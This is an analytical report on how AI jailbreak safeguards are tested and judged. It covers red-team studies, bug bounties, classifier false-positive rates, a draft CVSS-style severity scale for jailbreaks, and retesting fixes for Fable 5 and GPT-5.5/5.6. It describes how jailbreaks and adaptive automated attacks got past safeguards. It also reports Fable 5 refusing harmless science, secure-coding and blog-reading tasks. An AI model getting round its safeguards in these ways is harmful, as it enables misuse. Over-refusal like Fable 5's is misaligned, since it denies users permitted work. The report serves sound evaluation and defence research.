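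Studies in 2026 found that attacks are much more effective when they learn from failed attempts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three AI judges checked every apparent success by majority vote. The models blocked nearly all the attacks that used fixed disguises, and most of the successful attacks were ones that adjusted to the model's responses. Franco (2026), who heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, added Fable 5.1 to the comparison.

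*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how well four companies' models resisted combinations of widely available techniques, leaving out adaptive attacks. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

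Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of about $278 each. With expert guidance, the counts rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the random combinations were a representative sample, a result of zero in 1,000 shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of all the combinations work. But the pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so up to about 300,000 working ones could remain. Timm and colleagues account for this by giving a minimum cost for models on which they found no working combination, and they note that the true cost could be far higher. They also say that passing their test does not show that a model is secure.

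In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by October the company had compared its own automated attacker with participants in its bug bounties for biological safeguards. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

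This is encouraging for a small government team, which could run such an automated search over a weekend and have its experts spend their time on the results. It also makes an unclaimed bounty weaker evidence that the safeguards work, since people may have missed a jailbreak that a well-built program would have found in two days.

### The tests of Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic collected several kinds of evidence on Fable 5's cyber safeguards before it released the model. Most testers worked from a common set of offensive tasks, which Anthropic chose because older Claude models could usually complete them. If a tester failed, the safeguards had probably worked, since the model was able to do the tasks. The results come from Anthropic's system card.

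| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
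| 10a Labs | Mostly as above | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Uneven blocking of borderline requests, no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks, single requests | No compliance with harmful requests |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single requests, then for some multi-step work |
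| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

The 1,000 hours Anthropic mentioned at launch were all spent on Opus 4.8. The bounty used the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. A probe uses a model's internal activity to select which traffic the classifier examines, and Anthropic has to train one for each model. Anthropic believes the two systems are similar but acknowledges they are not identical. Fable 5 received only the 2,000 private submissions, made over a short period by verified participants.

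Unlike a real attacker, participants in both bounties also couldn't use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, and it completed 5% of the tasks against the new safeguards. It completed 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with those models' normal safeguards, so the new safeguards made a large difference. Anthropic says the task set included simple, dual-use tasks and doesn't regard the 5% as a sign of serious weakness.

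UK AISI's result deserves more weight than the few lines it gets in the system card. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps in a row, though they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The public bounty had got less far in 1,000 hours. Testing hours from different groups clearly can't be added together, and a short test by a strong team may be more useful than a longer public one.

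UK AISI reasonably warned against using its times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Still, Anthropic said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and UK AISI was still modifying its attack when the model went on sale. So Anthropic released Fable 5 before it knew whether the safeguards would hold up that long against the testers most likely to break them.

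No one running the listed tests reported the technique that Amazon's researchers found days later. The testers were mostly trying to complete clearly offensive tasks, so their results offered little protection against a dispute over borderline work.

### Live traffic and false alarms

Only live traffic shows how a classifier treats ordinary users. It is also the hardest evidence to interpret, because nobody labels real requests as harmful or harmless when they arrive.

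Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, about 1%, are correct. Both of the classifier's rates are good, but harmless requests are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones it catches. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01%. Banning an account after a single flag from such a classifier would be unwise.

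The table also shows why the number of flags is a poor measure of misses. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads and detection falls from 99% to 50%. Missed harmful requests rise from 1 to 50, but total flags fall only from 10,098 to 10,049. A developer watching total flags would see a drop of about half a percent and probably take it for noise.

The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption, since nobody outside the companies knows the real proportion and the companies may not know it either. The calculation also treats each request separately. Attackers usually send many requests from the same accounts, and an account that sets off 30 flags in an hour is much more suspicious than 30 accounts with one flag each. Monitoring whole accounts can therefore find attackers who would be hard to pick out from single requests. Attackers can respond by spreading their requests over many accounts.

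Live figures also leave out traffic that the classifiers don't screen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations with Claude models ran without the biological classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026. A block rate calculated from screened requests would have excluded those conversations. A reviewer should first ask which products, customers and staff the classifiers cover, and then how often they work.

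### What Fable 5's false positives cost

At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers passed fewer than 5% of sessions to Opus 4.8. Tech Jack Solutions pointed out that this average means little to people whose work tends to trigger the classifiers. Independent testers soon measured the effect on such work, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collected their results.

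Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI also scored the model both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 got 93.18% with Opus 4.8 filling in for refusals. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The same change lowered its score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because almost all the lost points were in a few fields.

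These are not strictly false positive rates, because Anthropic meant to block some of the questions. But graduate exam questions aren't usually requests for help with weapons, so most of the blocked ones were probably harmless. The tests also contain far more hard science than ordinary traffic does. The effect of a block depends on how someone uses the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answers instead, while a programmer using the API gets a refusal unless they have switched on the substitute.

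On Anthropic's own fixed set of harmless requests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% through the API and 0.49% in the app. The set covers sensitive topics from across the usage policy, so it probably contains few of the science and programming questions that caused false positives. Anthropic also ran the test with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and an answer from Opus 4.8 may not count as a refusal. A reader who saw only the 0.01% figure would have thought that false positives were almost nonexistent.

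Security researchers complained as well. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM wrote that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, a veteran researcher, said that merely asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic classified secure coding as benign in the categories it published in July, so those blocks were false positives by its own definition.

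Biology users were affected most, because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and checked that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

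The announcement doesn't give a detection rate for either the old or the new version of the classifier. Blocks could have fallen 85% because the classifier got better at telling a student from a weapon-maker, or because it became more lenient. Anthropic describes the first, and its account of the new rules and training data makes that plausible. A reviewer could check by running the same harmful requests and jailbreaks against both versions. If detection stays level while false positives fall, the classifier has improved.

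### Why blocking one technique reveals little about others

If CAISI tested 299 variations of Amazon's technique and found no failures, the result would support Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for variations of that technique. It would not support a percentage for other techniques, because the testers sampled none of them. Anthropic had also trained the classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, so success there was unsurprising.

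Timm and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this. Developers quickly patch jailbreaks that circulate widely, so exact copies tend to stop working, but an attacker can often build a new version from the same idea. The results for Fable 5 fit this pattern. The model completely resisted 30 public jailbreaks in the unnamed partner's test, but UK AISI's testers developed a working one of their own within hours.

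Repairs can be just as uneven across fields. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in its replacement, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, it found about as many in Grok 4.5 as before, or more, so testing only biology would have overstated the improvement.

Blocking a known technique is still worth doing because most would-be attackers copy what others have found, and a patch stops them. If developers restructure their safeguards to deal with a whole class of weakness, as Anthropic did in 2025, the safeguards may also block attacks that nobody has tried yet. Training the classifier on some techniques and testing it on others that the developer has never seen shows whether this has worked. The share of unseen techniques it blocks is a much better guide to how it will handle new jailbreaks than its score on the one just patched.

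The result of a classifier test depends on which attacks the testers choose. UK AISI published a case study in November 2026 on how the choice of attack can make tests of AI monitors misleading. A developer or reviewer who wanted a high score could get one by choosing weak attacks, even if they reported the results accurately.

### GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, which is a substantial improvement if both models were given the same tests.

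The 8.5% figure measures only the model's trained refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers over the whole system, looks for abuse afterwards and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Those layers would presumably have stopped some of the 8.5%, so the figure probably understates how well the complete product resists attack. OpenAI did not publish an equivalent figure for all the layers together.

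The result is also harder to trust because OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how many tests were run, how it chose the jailbreaks or whether the model had trained on similar ones. OpenAI says it checks that earlier jailbreaks remain blocked, which is sensible, but a test set made up largely of old jailbreaks would overstate how well a new model resists new ones. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past the refusals within eight attempts.

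OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. It expects the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends and warns that they may interrupt work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. A model can raise its refusal rate by refusing more requests of every kind, so without a matching figure for harmless requests, no one can tell how much of the improvement from 59% to 91.5% comes from better telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

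OpenAI's 91.5% and Anthropic's 96.94% and 99% come from different tests, so we can't conclude from them that Astra has the weakest protection. OpenAI's figure comes from requests designed to break through one layer of defence. Anthropic's 96.94% comes from harmful requests with no jailbreak, and its 99% comes from a single technique, Amazon's, that Anthropic's engineers had just learned to block. OpenAI's test may well have been the hardest of the three.

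## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

If any jailbreak were enough to hold up a release, no frontier model would reach the public. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that UK AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Testers in January had spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newest defences without finding a universal jailbreak, but they did find narrower ones.

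Better engineering probably won't eliminate jailbreaks. In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. A reviewer who finds a jailbreak therefore still has to decide how serious it is.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

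Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within the safety margin or just beyond it. For example, a classifier might block a user's request to search their own code for simple security holes, and the user might reword it until the model answers. The classifier has failed, but the developer would have preferred to allow the request had it been sure it was harmless.

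A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one behaviour that the safeguards exist to stop, such as writing working exploits for one kind of flaw. Anthropic usually rates such a jailbreak as low to moderate in severity, because a cyberattack takes several steps and the jailbreak helps with only one.

Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information from a model, including for processes that take many exchanges. Getting a model to say something toxic once does not meet this description.

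People disagree about how much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. CNAS gives the example of "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked on requests about hacking, weapons and sexual content. Anthropic requires a universal jailbreak to work on only one class of harm, and FAR.AI also applied its 75% success threshold to one field at a time. A reviewer who reports a universal jailbreak should therefore state which fields it covers and how often it works.

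Severity also depends on the model's capabilities, as well as the jailbreak's breadth. A narrow jailbreak of a strong model could do more harm than a universal jailbreak of a weak one, for example by exposing a flaw in software that millions of people use.

### The industry's severity scale

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it said it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic published an early draft in July.

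In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match three of the four in Anthropic's draft, so much of the industry now supports the basic approach. No government appears to have adopted either version.

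The four criteria in Anthropic's July draft work as follows.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Ordinary tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does one technique work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
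| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn a known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. If only one of 20 possible exploits from a jailbroken model works, the capability gain is smaller, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the one that works.

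Reviewers add the four scores to get a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels, numbered 0 to 4, are Informational, Low, Medium, High and Critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated Informational, however easy or widespread it is.

Reviewers can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger. They might raise it because the jailbreak has already exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer can't block the jailbreak quickly, or because it becomes much worse when combined with another known jailbreak.

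Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have been very valuable to attackers, but one that finds it today gives them nothing because every scanner already detects it. A severity score therefore needs to state its date and the tools used for comparison.

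The scale should also determine how quickly a developer responds, but Anthropic has made only one firm promise about timing. For the most severe class, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example sets a very high bar: a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The announcement sets no deadline in hours or days and makes no commitment for less severe jailbreaks, so a reviewer who reports one can't tell from it whether to expect a fix in a day or a month.

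### Criticism and a rival proposal

Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. A flaw's basic CVSS score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using the flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. The newsletter cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on those scores.

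The draft's jailbreak scale similarly has no criterion for what the jailbroken system can do. The same technique is much more dangerous against an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. A government reviewer can't examine every customer's set-up, but could reasonably score the jailbreak against the most powerful tools that the developer offers with the model.

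Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to merge with a broader AI scoring system from OWASP, a security organisation. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and has an interest in its success. The other founding members come from NIST and the NSA as well as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and this mix would make it harder for developers to control the result.

CNAS proposed a different scale four days before Anthropic announced its own. Under it, CAISI and the NSA would judge a jailbreak by its universality, its depth, the danger of what it unlocks, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. Most of these criteria overlap with the industry's, but depth is a useful addition because it distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working through a conversation or a long task by an AI agent. With Fable 5, UK AISI's testers got single answers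 well before they got several malicious steps in a row.

CNAS also wants the agencies to reproduce each reported attack, try variations and test it on other companies' models before they score it. If the agencies had published the results of such a test in June, much of the argument about Amazon's report would have been unnecessary.

### The dispute over Amazon's report

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write an exploit for one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. It says many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

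If those results are right, the capability gain was zero and Amazon's jailbreak was Informational, the lowest level on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no cyber ability unique to Mythos 5 and placed it in the minor category, along with every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June.

Many outside security experts also thought the government had overreacted. More than 100 people eventually signed the open letter against the order, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access*. The letter called it "dangerous" to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason, as quoted in *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). In Scientific American, Peter Swire, a law professor, compared the order to US limits on encryption exports in the 1990s, many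 of which the Clinton administration later loosened.

These were mostly arguments about the model's general abilities and the harm to defenders, which experts could make without seeing Amazon's evidence. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist, is a rare exception. Resilient Cyber reports that she discussed on a podcast how she had reviewed parts of the report, and cites her alongside Anthropic's account of the bypass as routine defensive work.

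Officials described something far more serious. If six companies really had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 within days of its launch, as Fox Business reported, the jailbreak would score high for capability gain, breadth and discoverability, and the same event would be rated High or Critical instead of Informational.

The government has published no evidence for this claim, but there is still a good argument for its caution. Amazon's demonstration showed only what its researchers had asked for, not everything the technique could do. The classifiers were supposed to block exploit writing and had failed. On 12 June nobody could be sure what else would get through, and Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous for the public without safeguards. By this reasoning, officials had to worry about the most the jailbreak could do, but Anthropic compared weaker models only with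 what had been demonstrated.

This is a strong case for urgent testing and perhaps for a short suspension. It became weaker as the suspension went on, because testers could try the technique on harder tasks. After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, Anthropic published its conclusion that the jailbreak added little risk, even though the classifiers failed. Officials have not publicly shown the jailbreak producing a more dangerous output. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view.

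Amazon's finding also shows a problem with how the draft scores discoverability. A technique gets zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but a full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. Amazon found its technique within two days and reported it privately, so a reviewer could justify a score at either end. Scoring how hard the technique was to find would be safer, because a criminal could find it independently even if the company that reported it keeps it confidential.

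### When weaker models are a fair comparison

The risk a jailbreak adds is the difference between what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and what they could do with the best alternative. If Haiku 4.5 will write the same exploit when asked, a criminal has no reason to spend time jailbreaking Fable 5, and withdrawing Fable 5 protects nobody from that exploit. The argument is especially strong when an alternative is Chinese, because the US government can't take it off the market.

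The comparison is fair only if the weaker model can do the same job from the same starting point, about as reliably and without a jailbreak of its own. Anthropic said on 12 June that other models could find the vulnerabilities "without requiring a bypass", as Fox Business quoted it. In its later post, Anthropic didn't say whether this was also true of the exploit, or give the prompts or the number of attempts. These details could change the result, because a model has a much easier task when someone has pointed it to the faulty lines of code than when it must search a whole program.

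Even a fair comparison of single answers can miss small gains that compound over the steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the jailbroken model succeeds at each step 90% of the time while a weaker model succeeds 60% of the time. A tester who gives the weaker model three independent tries at one step will see at least one success about 94% of the time, and may well conclude that it can do the same work. But if each model gets only one try per step, the jailbroken model completes the whole attack about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and the weaker one about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), which makes the jailbroken model nearly 60 times as likely to finish.

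Real attackers can retry some steps, which narrows the gap, but other steps may alert the victim if they fail. Testers have to run complete tasks on both models to measure the gap.

Speed and autonomy cause a similar problem. If two models can write the same exploit but only one can also find the target, run the attack and fix its own errors overnight, comparing the exploits misses the main difference between the models. Anthropic's own study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 found that high-risk attackers now differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how well they organised the work, and no longer in technical skill.

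Under the draft scale, a jailbreak can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A reviewer would need to measure that reduction, and checking whether a weaker model can eventually produce the same code doesn't measure it.

The comparison models may also be unsafe. In July, for example, FAR.AI cheaply jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a poorly protected model sets the baseline, every other developer can argue that a jailbreak of its own model gives attackers nothing new. Two developers with equally weak safeguards could each make this argument by citing the other's model.

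Restricting only one of those models would still do little good, so the comparison is a sound objection to singling out one company, but it doesn't show that the shared ability is harmless. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing a minimum standard for all developers, built from defences that some already use. A reviewer could score a jailbreak twice, once against everything now available and once against only the models that meet such a standard. A large difference between the scores would mean other models need fixing too.

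The industry already knew that choosing a baseline is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question a year before the dispute over Fable 5.

### Two invented jailbreaks

Suppose reviewers find two jailbreaks in Larkspur 3, the invented model from the sample scope statement. One is narrow and the other is universal. The narrow jailbreak gets the model to find a type of flaw in hospital scanning equipment that no other available model can find. A skilled user needs a day of retries to find each flaw, and the reviewers took three weeks to discover the jailbreak. The universal jailbreak is a single piece of text that gets the model to answer most prohibited cyber requests. It usually works the first time, and somebody has posted it on a public forum, but the answers are only somewhat better than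 those from weaker models.

For simplicity, the table scores every criterion from 0 to 4, the range that Anthropic uses for capability gain.

| Criterion | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4: finds flaws that other models can't | 2: somewhat better than the alternatives |
| Breadth | 1: one type of flaw | 4: most kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1: a day of skilled work each time | 4: usually works the first time |
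| Discoverability | 0: took experts three weeks, still confidential | 4: already public |
| Total out of 16 | 6 | 14 |

The universal jailbreak scores much higher and deserves the faster response because many people can use it immediately. Larkspur should not restore the model until it has blocked that jailbreak. The narrow jailbreak's total is probably too low. One of those flaws could endanger patients in hundreds of hospitals, so reviewers would have good reason to raise the level, as the draft allows for this kind of output. Larkspur would have to warn the equipment's manufacturer as well as repair its classifier.

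Now suppose a competitor releases a model the following week that freely gives answers as good as those the universal jailbreak unlocks. The jailbreak's capability gain falls to zero, so scoring stops and its rating drops from near the top of the scale to Informational. That rating is defensible as an estimate of added harm, but Larkspur's safeguards are as broken as before. If Larkspur uses the same classifiers on a stronger model next spring, the same jailbreak might unlock something much worse. The reviewers should therefore report how completely the safeguards failed, separately from the severity score.

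### The missing threshold

No public rule specifies what score should block a release or who makes that decision. Anthropic wrote in June that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. CNAS lists possible responses, including patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, verifying users' identities, and cutting off public access, but it doesn't tie them to particular scores.

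Recent decisions don't establish a rule either. UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April led to no export controls (CNAS describes the order against Fable 5 as the first of its kind). Two months later, Fable 5 went offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considers minor. Fable 5's stronger underlying abilities may justify some of the difference, but comparing the two jailbreaks would do little to help a developer predict the next decision. The Commerce Secretary also made the Fable 5 decision without publishing a technical finding.

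The companies that wrote the scale have an interest in where any threshold falls. Anthropic was drafting it while arguing that a jailbreak of its own model was harmless, and that jailbreak would be placed at the lowest level under the rule that scoring stops when there is no capability gain. Amazon found the jailbreak, helped to draft the scale and is one of Anthropic's largest investors. The criteria may still be sound, and developers know more than anyone else about how jailbreaks work, but these interests make it unwise to let a developer score its own case. The rule against lowering a score offers little protection if the developer can choose low scores for the four criteria at the start.

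People who report jailbreaks already face this problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of those companies before release.

Microsoft helped draft the scale. Its paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It says governments should build on industry's existing work when setting safety standards but keep authority over the requirements. For jailbreaks, a public body could keep the industry's four criteria, set the threshold and check the scores.

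Until then, reviewers and developers can agree on a threshold in the scope statement before testing begins. Larkspur might promise not to restore its model while any jailbreak that two reviewers from outside the company rate High or above remains open. Neither side could then move the threshold after seeing the results, although the Commerce Department could still ignore it.

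## Retesting the fix within the release schedule

When reviewers report a jailbreak, the developer reproduces it, changes the safeguards and returns the new version for them to attack again. The reviewers often find another weakness, and the process repeats. A developer that announces a fix may have gone through all these steps, or may have changed a setting without testing the result. The announcement is therefore easier to judge if the developer says whether the fix was retested and by whom.

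OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a complete cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that the company ran on its own system in the summer of 2026. An automated search had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three related models. OpenAI tried it on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With nothing blocked, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and repeated the attack, and the model solved none. The test with nothing blocked is easy to leave out, but it shows that the attack didn't fail only because the jailbreak had confused the model.

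The final score of zero covers only that attack, so reviewers also need to try variations the developer hasn't seen. They need to rerun old jailbreaks too (regression testing), because a fix for one jailbreak can make another work again.

Reviewers retesting a fix need to send harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the biology safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The share of dangerous requests refused rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, but the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

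### Why a verdict covers only the version tested

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits. With Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. A reviewer who tested the wrong setting would misjudge what the public gets.

Settings can also differ between models sold under one name. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to write something harmful. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Luna, the smallest model, has no activation classifiers. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ, so retraining a model may weaken its classifier even if the classifier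 itself is unchanged.

Some settings depend on the customer. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. This precaution is sensible, but a red-teamer who has sent hundreds of malicious requests may be testing a stricter version of the model than a criminal would get with a new account. Reviewers need to know which version their accounts receive.

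A reviewer who assumes that a newer model is at least as well protected at every layer may be wrong. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, which measures only trained refusals, GPT-5.5 responded safely 95.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3% and GPT-6 Astra 99.8%. The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is small, and other layers may have made up for it.

A model's full name may not identify what a reviewer tested. In August OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding product. A report on "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore has to state which version the reviewer tested and in which product.

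### The unverified repair of GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released the model on 23 April 2026. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in tasks where the model acts as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). UK AISI could not verify the final configuration before the release because the version it received had "a configuration issue".

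OpenAI did not explain what the issue was or why it could not correct it in time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the issue in the deployed version. That would be more serious, because the public would have been using a misconfigured product. OpenAI itself refers to the version it provided to UK AISI. If OpenAI's account is right, the testers had a faulty copy, and their results don't show how strong the public version was.

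OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns run by outside red-teamers. It reported that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns", a phrase that, read literally, excludes UK AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI presumably tested that jailbreak against the final version too, but the card contains no result.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that "we do not know if GPT-5.5 is actually safe to release" and that the public has only OpenAI's word. This is slightly overstated, because people outside the company had also attacked the final version. But OpenAI itself reported their results, and the team that had broken the earlier version in six hours was the obvious one to check the fix. Whether the fix worked mattered because the model had sometimes completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company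 network in UK AISI's capability tests, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

With a working copy, UK AISI could probably have rerun its known jailbreak within a day. A short delay might therefore have shown whether the repair stopped that attack, though an open-ended search for new jailbreaks would have taken longer. The failure is also easy to prevent if the developer and the testers send the same few dozen requests on the first day of a retest and compare which ones are blocked. If the results differ, the testers have the wrong version.

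### GPT-5.6: a universal jailbreak in every round

OpenAI gave testers much more time with GPT-5.6. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, 23 days before the limited preview and 36 days before the public launch on 9 July. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI through several rounds of attack and repair. Its testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy and live classifier results. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Some let the tested model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. Many took only hours to develop, and the jailbreaks did not appear to make the model less capable.

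OpenAI wrote that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported. It was more definite about the private testers' findings, saying it had mitigated all of them before launch, though the difference in wording may mean nothing. OpenAI does not report that UK AISI tried its last jailbreaks again after the fixes, and UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

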